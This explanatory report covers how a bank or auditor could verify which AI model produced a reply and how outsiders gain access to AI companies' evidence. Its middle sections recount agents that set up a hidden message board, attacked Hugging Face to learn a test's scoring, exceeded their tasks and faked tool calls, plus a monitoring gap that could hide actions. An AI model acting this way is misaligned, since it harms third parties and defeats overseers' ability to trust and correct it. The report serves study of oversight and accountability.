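A host can make detection harder by using a different model for only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy of the model, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest host. A host could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

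Mei and colleagues designed their test for partial substitution. The reference copy is used to score how unlikely each of the host's answers is, compared with what the copy would typically write. Honest hosts use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute adds a few answers that stand out. The method therefore adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the score expected for the reference copy. It flags the host if that count exceeds a limit, which ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

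The results depend heavily on the substitute. The table shows how often the test caught a host that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests for Qwen3.8-27B with another model:

| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
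| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last row matters to the bank because an old version is a likely substitute. If a host forgot to update some of its machines, this test could miss the fault.

Across 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. However, a service that openly adds its own instructions failed 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. Services running 4-bit copies passed on short answers, so the test is a poor check for quantisation. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip. Mei and colleagues also set the limits of two older tests, including one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Neither test then detected the 10% substitution in any of the main short-answer comparisons.

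The newer test needs only one answer per prompt, so with suitable calibration the bank could apply it to ordinary replies it has already logged. The host would then have no special test prompts to recognise. The bank would still need the model's weights.

An agent's choice of tools may be better evidence of which model is running than the wording of its replies. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often two models choose each tool for the same types of request. Suppose that when a customer disputes a fee, the reference copy looks up the fee rule first in 70% of cases and refunds the fee straight away in 30%. If the host's model does each in 50% of cases, the squared differences sum to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The bank would then check whether a difference that large could be due to chance.

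Any statistical test from outside assesses a batch of answers, so even a perfect result on Thursday morning would not establish which model answered at 19:42 on Tuesday, when the host may have been busier. Testing at random times, including evenings, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Re-running recorded answers

A verifier with the model's weights can also check a particular past reply by giving a trusted copy the same input. The copy should in principle produce the same reply, but small rounding differences can make its reply differ.

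Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips do billions of these additions, in an order that can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests they are processing. A tiny difference in the results can change one word of a model's output, and every later word depends on that one.

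Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and produced 80 different answers. A verifier who required an exact match would therefore accuse many honest hosts of running a different system.

#### Fingerprints of the calculation

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, deal with rounding by comparing numbers from inside the model. Their method works as follows:

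1. While the model writes, the host takes the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer, once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
2. The host compresses the values into a fingerprint of 258 bytes and stores it with the reply.
3. The verifier gives a trusted copy the whole conversation, including the reply, and recalculates the values.
4. The verifier accepts the reply if the differences stay within fixed limits. One limit allows at most 38 of the 128 values to disagree in rough size.

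In tests on different chips and software, unaltered reruns disagreed on at most 28 values, while adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 disagreements. The method made no errors when Ong and colleagues used it to check for a different model, a changed prompt or a change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. Changes to 8-bit precision were harder to distinguish from ordinary rounding, and small amounts of extra training may also go undetected.

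The fingerprints take up about 8 bytes per token, roughly twice the size of the text, so storage is manageable. Even if the model had written all of the bank's 10 gigabytes of daily text, the fingerprints would take up about 20 gigabytes a day.

However, the method has a serious gap because the fingerprint shows only that the genuine model processed the text, not that it generated the text. A host could generate a reply with a cheaper model and then run that reply through the genuine model to get a valid fingerprint.

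#### Repeating the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the software chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores before picking the highest. The software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier with the seed can reproduce them.

Suppose the verifier's copy gives "refund" a total of 8.31 and "payment" a total of 8.30, but the host's reply contains "payment". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the total for "payment" were only 3.00, the gap of 5.31 would point to a different model or setting. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

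With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit copies from unaltered ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the host and verifier used different chips, the method with its standard scoring could not reliably detect a change as small as a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for one model.

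This check needs no stored fingerprint, but the host has to share the seed and its exact method of choosing tokens. If the host refuses, the bank can request answers at temperature zero, which involve no random choice. However, the host could then run the claimed model for those requests and a different one for the rest.

Karvonen and colleagues also offer a compressed fingerprint for short replies, which detected 4-bit copies within two tokens. On one difficult pairing of chips, it matched TOPLOC's accuracy using 7.25 bytes per token instead of 32. It has the same gap as TOPLOC, so they recommend combining it with the seed check for critical uses.

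#### Checking a random sample

The verifier can re-run a sample of replies rather than all of them, using the same rule of thumb as for sampling transcripts. If a host substitutes 10% of its replies, re-running 30 random ones gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitute, provided that the check always recognises one.

Rechecking is also quicker than generating a reply, because the copy can read the whole text at once instead of token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on computers that its organisers did not control, reports that checks with TOPLOC ran up to 100 times faster than the original generation. The organisers rewarded valid results and penalised invalid ones. The computers' owners could not predict which results would be checked, so they had reason to be honest about all of them.

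Re-running is the most direct way for the bank to examine Tuesday's conversation, as long as it kept the full input, the replies, the settings and the seed. The main obstacle is access to the weights. A developer can check hosts that resell its model, and an auditor might do so under a confidentiality agreement, but a customer of a closed model normally can't. Karvonen and colleagues have also not tested their method on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the large one checks it.

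### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation doesn't require the verifier to see the weights, because the evidence comes from the host's hardware. It usually involves four steps:

1. As the server starts, the hardware takes a hash of each piece of software before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements. They can cover the model's weights too.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a key that its software can't read.
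3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the customer's computer encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.

The bank would know which software and weights the server had loaded. To link them to Tuesday's conversation, it would also need the server to sign each reply with a key covered by the attestation. Neither the attestation nor the signed replies would show that the model's decision was right.

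Running a model in a chip's secure mode slows it only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without secure mode. Secure mode reduced the number of tokens per second by about 3% with 64 requests at once and by 15% with a single request.

#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The most developed public example is Apple's service for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company records the measurements of all the service's software in a public, append-only log. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log, so it would send nothing to a server that Apple started with unlisted software.

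Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of listing it in the log, so devices may trust a release before outsiders can examine it. However, the hash already in the log prevents Apple from later publishing a harmless version in its place. Researchers can run a release on a Mac, modify it and check the log's consistency, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple pays for reports of important flaws. It publishes only part of the source code, so researchers must analyse much of the system in compiled form.

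The design protects users' privacy, but it would be a poor model for the bank's record-keeping. The servers delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose logging. Outsiders can check which software ran, but Apple keeps no transcript of what the software did for a particular user. A bank that used similar servers would have to keep the transcripts on its own systems.

Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for components that could leak user data must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, and Apple keeps an append-only record of every machine in the service. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

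Google relied more on an outside auditor for the first release of its own service, Private AI Compute, and planned to add more attestation later. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), reviewed selected components, including the system for matching software against a transparency log. Such an audit covers the design and the parts examined, but users can't use it to check the server that handles their next request.

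#### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach a device to its memory and extract protected information. SecurityWeek reports that one of these attacks, TEE.fail, worked against the current security features of Intel and AMD processors. It also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on those processors.

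The vendors replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix.

This seriously limits attestation as a check on hosts, because the host usually has physical control of the machines. Attestation still makes large-scale cheating harder, since staff would have to tamper with hardware instead of changing a setting. Apple tries to address physical attacks. It photographs server components in high resolution before sealing the machines, has an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre, and prevents anyone from steering a chosen user's requests to a particular server.

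Hardware also depends on firmware, the low-level software inside it. In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed a flaw in AMD firmware that could have let a malicious host compromise protected machines. Google had already applied a fix. The bank should store the firmware version with each attestation, because a flaw discovered next year could weaken evidence collected this year.

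### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a calculation is correct without revealing some of the numbers in it. With a proof of this kind, the bank would need neither the model's weights nor trust in the host's hardware:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The host runs the model and expresses each step of the calculation as equations.
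3. The host produces a proof that the equations hold for the committed weights, the bank's input and the reply.
4. The bank checks the proof against the published commitment.

Checking a calculation can take much less computing than repeating it. Most of a model's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a host claims that table A times table B equals table C. The verifier can pick a random column of numbers, r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. Zero-knowledge systems use related shortcuts and add cryptography to hide the tables.

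Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check, and it was 183 kilobytes long. If each of the bank's 2 million daily steps took that long to prove, about 9,000 machines would have to run around the clock. If only 100 steps a day prepared payments, one machine could prove those in about 11 hours.

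Proofs for larger models would take longer. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds of proving for one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version, after 986 seconds generating commitments. If every token needed a separate proof, a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days to prove, even without the commitments. If proving time rose in proportion to model size, one pass through the largest open Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, would take more than six hours at zkLLM's speed on the 7-billion-parameter model.

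Researchers are trying several ways round this cost:

| System | Approach | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NanoZK* (2026) | Proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once | About 6.9 kilobytes per layer | That size covers layers up to 768 values wide, while Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 |
| The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* | Commits to the whole calculation with a hash tree, then opens selected parts | 5.8 milliseconds to commit and about 12 to check | A 3.4-megabyte proof that reveals some of the weights |
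| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | Proves how a developer trained a model | Covers model sizes from 125 million to 13 billion parameters | Times added up from separate operations, not measured in complete training runs |

The lighter protocol is fast enough for routine use, but it doesn't provide the secrecy that makes zero-knowledge proofs attractive for closed models. Proofs of training concern a model's origins and can't show which model produced a particular response.

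The commitment fixes a set of weights, but even with a perfect proof that needs little computation, the bank still has to know that it tested those same weights before launch. Converting the model for a proof system can also make it differ from the one tested, because these systems generally work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. Ong and colleagues warn that this conversion can reduce a model's quality and rule out the fast software that hosts normally use.

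### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the verifier can access and what the bank stored at the time. If the log holds only the replies and a model name, nobody can add a seed or an attestation later.

| Verifier's situation | Suitable method | Evidence needed from Tuesday | What the verifier can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer of an open model who sees only its replies | Statistical test against a reference copy | A batch of logged prompts and replies, or none if testing the service now | Whether the host's answers differ from the reference copy's |
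| A customer of a closed model who sees only its replies | Comparison with the customer's own earlier answers | Answers to a fixed set of prompts | Whether the service has changed since |
| A developer or auditor with the weights | Re-running a random sample | Full inputs, replies, settings, and seeds or fingerprints | Whether particular replies fit the claimed model |
| A bank or regulator without the weights, dealing with a host that uses secure hardware | Attestation | The signed measurements, firmware version and signed replies | Which software and weights the server had loaded, unless someone tampered with the hardware |
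| A regulator without the weights who doesn't trust the host's hardware | Zero-knowledge proof, for small models and a few important decisions | The proof, or enough data for the host to produce one later | Whether the committed weights produced the reply |

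## Letting outsiders see: publication, incident reports and inspection

The companies being examined hold nearly all the evidence for these checks. The customer who lost €900 has only an account statement and whatever the bank decides to send.

The table lists several ways outsiders can get access to the evidence, from shallowest to deepest. It compares them with the four claims an investigator has to settle: which system ran, what it did, whether the rules permitted it, and whether the record is complete.

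| Form of access | Which claims it can settle | Who can withhold what |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | None alone, though they can supply the rule for judging whether an action was permitted | The company can leave out anything the law doesn't require |
| Incident reports | What the system did, in the company's own account | The company judges first whether an event counts, and the state may keep the report confidential |
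| Answers to a regulator | Potentially all four, if the regulator asks for the right records and the company kept them | The company can dispute a demand, and the regulator may not publish the answers |
| Controlled access to transcripts | What the system did and often whether the rules permitted it. Completeness needs a second source | The company selects the transcripts and can redact the findings |
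| Staff placed inside the company | Potentially all four, for the systems they may examine | The company can put data and employees off limits and redact evidence |

### Published documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they publish. Its 100 indicators cover how companies build their main model and what happens after its release. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had revised the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The subjects companies disclosed least about included how people use the models after release and with what effects.

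For the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, researchers looked for 45 kinds of public information about each of 30 agent products. They found no results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no outside testing for 23. Twelve agents either gave customers no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a usage limit. A bank that bought one of those twelve would have to build its own monitoring.

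Both indexes measure disclosure, so a company could earn points with a misleading statement. Published policies are still useful to an investigator. If the bank's website promised on Tuesday that an employee approves every payment to a new recipient, the customer can hold the bank to that rule.

A public document can also be accurate and leave out what matters most. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees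 that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which someone with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

### Incident reports

Several new laws require companies to report serious failures. The American laws cover "frontier developers", the companies that develop the most powerful models, and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems.

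| Law | Events to report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
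| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Set by each member state |

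Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause of an incident. This duty depends on the high-risk classification that the EU has postponed, so it will matter little before December 2027.

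These laws would probably not reveal the €900 payment, because the loss is too small and the bank's agent is probably not a high-risk system. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have to be reported. According to National Law Review, California requires a report of loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and there is no public sign that anyone was harmed. The duty to report would then depend on another trigger, whether the agents' deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would be the first to judge that.

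Reports to California are also exempt from public records requests, according to the text of the law as reproduced by Counsel Stack. State legislators and the governor can see them, but CalMatters (2025) notes that passages may be removed from their copies as trade secrets. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to National Law Review. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel for both the reports and the summaries.

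The state will begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by 1 January 2027. Until the first one appears, the public can't tell how many incident reports companies have filed.

Public databases fill only part of this gap. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports, and the OECD's incident monitor scans news articles automatically, so both miss anything that journalists don't hear about. Anthropic itself did not notice the break-ins by its models until late July 2026, so a database built on news could not have listed them earlier. A rise in entries might mean more incidents or more press interest. The databases also can't provide a failure rate, because journalists don't report on the runs that went well.

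### Answers to a regulator

An authority with legal powers can ask for records that no reporting form covers. In October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, and on 16 November he sued the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. This is OpenAI's own count, and the incidents were not necessarily attacks.

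The number also depends on how well OpenAI searched its records. California argues in its complaint that the true extent is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over what it has found, but not transcripts that nobody kept.

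The lawsuit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on older law rather than SB 53. The unfair competition claim carries penalties of $2,500 per violation. In a statement reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI objected that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and promised to keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

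A financial regulator could find out much more from the bank, because it could demand the agent's log for the month, the record of approvals and the central ledger, and compare all three.

### Controlled access to transcripts

The best public example of outsiders reading transcripts is the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up in a store of software packages.

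These records show that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to cheat on a hacking test, often because their own task was impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

#### Who selects the transcripts

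OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that used the board but took no part in the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for any use of the board and provided 1,196 transcripts.

To check that the new set was complete, the investigators then drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the set for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. An auditor at the bank could do the same by drawing 100 payments from the ledger and looking for each one in the agent's log.

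#### What the investigators could not do

The investigators could not run the model that carried out most of the attack. This unreleased model, which OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read the agents' explanations for attacking, but could not test them with replays like the ones Anthropic ran for its own incidents.

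They did have GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the transcripts, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to analyse the records, so a model that took part in the incident helped to investigate it. They had little alternative to using AI. Even working ten hours a day for six days, three people would have had about eight minutes per transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR acknowledges that its AI assistants had much worse judgment than human researchers and that their work was hard to check.

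The agents faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, which made the records less reliable. The fakes the investigators noticed were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out larger ones designed to escape notice.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. These left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the attackers had got into its systems, and how good its own investigation was. The period covered ended on 13 July, although the agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that date. The company limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

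METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. A company that doesn't depend on invitations, or an inspector with a legal right of entry, would not face the same pressure.

### Staff inside the company

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have desks, computers and system access at the company they examine. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including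 one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Anthropic announced broader terms for METR on 15 October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms at length.

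| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | Only employees on an approved list, unless OpenAI is told first |
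| Company's power over findings | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can tell readers | Whether it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content | How redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the most extensive. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is at that level.

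Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects against publishing rumours, but it may also reduce an employee's warning to a note that information is missing.

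The other three organisations have different tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

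The agreements have drawn criticism because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Those messages could show whether staff had raised a problem that no formal document mentions. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

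None of these evaluators could settle the customer's complaint. Anthropic's evaluators cannot see customer data, and OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. Even an evaluator with complete access to the developer would lack the bank's approvals and ledger, so examining Tuesday's payment requires comparable access to the deployer.

#### A verdict without most of its evidence

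This autumn, METR completed a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its staff spent about 11 weeks working with internal data and employee interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

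Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

Outsiders still can't check the reasoning where evidence was redacted. One estimate did remain public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports benchmark growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it, so a second team with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. METR warns that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

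METR is also investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models, but in early December 2026 neither METR's *Updates* nor its front page listed a report on them. Anthropic's own account remains the main public source, and the company has already had to withdraw one explanation.

### The case for secrecy, and the replies

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

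This argument is reasonable against publication but weaker against showing the evidence to a few people in confidence. A UK House of Commons committee put that point to Anthropic. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of accelerating other developers.

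Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that some material should stay unpublished but argued that this doesn't prevent confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December. White had not explained in the letter why a confidential copy would be unsafe. The company could offer a compromise, such as letting a few members or technical advisers read the report in a secure room.

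Security is a second reason, since every additional person with access could leak information or have it stolen. AI companies also worry that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. METR (2026) describes precautions that include six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved may learn which developer they are working with. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole an access key for public models from METR and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time. Company devices that stay on the premises reduce the risk without limiting what an evaluator may read.

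The third reason is customers' privacy, which the deployer can often protect by removing names or choosing a narrower set of records. An auditor checking whether employees approved the bank's payments needs amounts, times and approvals, but could work with a random code in place of each account number. The customer can also consent to the release of Tuesday's transcript.

Trade secrets are the hardest to handle because the same fact can matter both to a competitor and for a safety assessment. If the company alone decides which facts to redact, it can remove the ones that count most against it. A neutral third party with access to the redacted and unredacted versions could rule on disputed redactions, but none of the arrangements described here includes one.

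### Judging whether an outside review was independent

A reviewer's freedom depends as much on the terms of the review as on the reviewer's reputation. These questions apply whether the review covers the bank's agent or a large developer.

1. **Who chose the reviewer?** Anthropic and OpenAI both select their own evaluators. A regulator, or a body that the company can't dismiss after a bad report, would be more independent.
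2. **Who pays?** METR lives on donations and takes no fees from the companies it assesses, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that they have given it free access and tokens. A reviewer should disclose such support, and losing it should not threaten the reviewer's survival.
3. **Who set the questions and the dates?** Look for obvious subjects that are missing, such as whether the safeguards worked.
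4. **Who selected the records?** The reviewer should be able to ask for more, and should compare them with a source that the company's logging software did not produce.
5. **Could the reviewer run the exact model that acted?** Companies can grant this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models.
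6. **Could employees speak in private?** If managers must approve each conversation, staff may hold back.
7. **Who could stop, delay or cut the report?** The reviewer should at least be free to disclose that redactions exist and whether its conclusions depend on them.
8. **Does the report separate public from private evidence?** In an earlier review of Anthropic's risks, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public material. Readers can then see which conclusions they have to take on trust.
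9. **Did anyone check the repairs?** After the pilot at OpenAI, the company told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. CNA reports that neither organisation had verified this.

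## Open and centralised record-keeping compared

The bank has so far kept its own log and decided who could see it. It could instead send the log to a regulator or publish part of it. In centralised record-keeping, one body holds the records and decides who may see them, while open record-keeping lets many independent parties read or check them.

Any record-keeping arrangement must specify who writes the records, who stores them and who may read them. Whoever writes a record controls whether it is complete, whoever stores it can alter or lose it, and whoever reads it may notice a fault. A bank that sends its log to a regulator every night changes who stores and reads it, but the log still lacks anything the bank's software failed to write.

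### Four designs

| Design | Who writes | Who stores | Who may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's private log | The bank's software | The bank | The bank, and anyone it or a court lets in |
| Regulator's registry | The bank's software, which sends copies of all payment records every night | The regulator, with the original at the bank | The regulator's staff |
| Public register | The bank, which files a description of each agent and a monthly count of failures | A public body | Anyone |
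| Private records with published hashes | The bank's software | The bank keeps the content, and witnesses keep the roots | Anyone can read the roots, and the bank shows entries to people entitled to see them |

The bank writes the records in all four designs, so none of them guarantees a complete log. A payment gateway that records every request before releasing the money would improve each one.

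### The €900 payment under each design

If an administrator deletes Tuesday's conversation from the agent's log on Wednesday to hide a faulty setting, the bank's ledger still records the payment.

| Design | What the customer learns | What the regulator learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private log | On Thursday, whatever the bank chooses to say | Nothing, unless someone complains | Nothing |
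| Regulator's registry | Whatever the regulator passes on, perhaps weeks later | On Wednesday, that the agent made an unapproved payment, if a rule checks the nightly copy | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes it |
| Public register | On Thursday, which agent the bank uses and which approval rule it promised to follow | The same as the public | At the end of the month, that there was one more failure, if the bank counts it |
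| Published hashes | On Thursday, that the bank can't produce an entry for which the customer holds a receipt | The same, once the customer complains | Nothing, unless someone reports the missing entry |

The registry is fastest here because the nightly copy left the bank before the deletion. If the administrator had deleted the conversation at 20:00 on Tuesday, the copy would have lacked it too. But a bank that published a new root every five minutes would by then have published one covering the entry from 19:42.

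Suppose the same malicious invoice reached 60 customers, three at each of 20 banks, and all the money went to one account. Each bank would see three odd payments, while the regulator would have records of all 60. Published hashes couldn't reveal the pattern, because a well-made hash hides the account number. The bank receiving the money would see the payments arrive, but not that AI agents had sent them.

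### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Private log | Regulator's registry | Public register | Published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Depends on the bank | Depends on the bank, but the regulator can compare banks | Only what the bank files | Depends on the bank |
| Resistance to alteration | Weak | Strong against the bank, weak against the regulator | Strong once others have copies | Strong, if the witnesses are honest |
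| Chance that an outsider notices a fault | Low | Depends on one body's staff | High for published facts, low for everything else | High for tampering, low for misconduct that nobody complains about |
| Privacy | One company holds the data | The state holds it too | Good for descriptions, very poor for transcripts | One company holds the data |
| Abuse by the keeper | The bank can hide its faults | Officials can search for people | Little to abuse | The bank can refuse to show entries |
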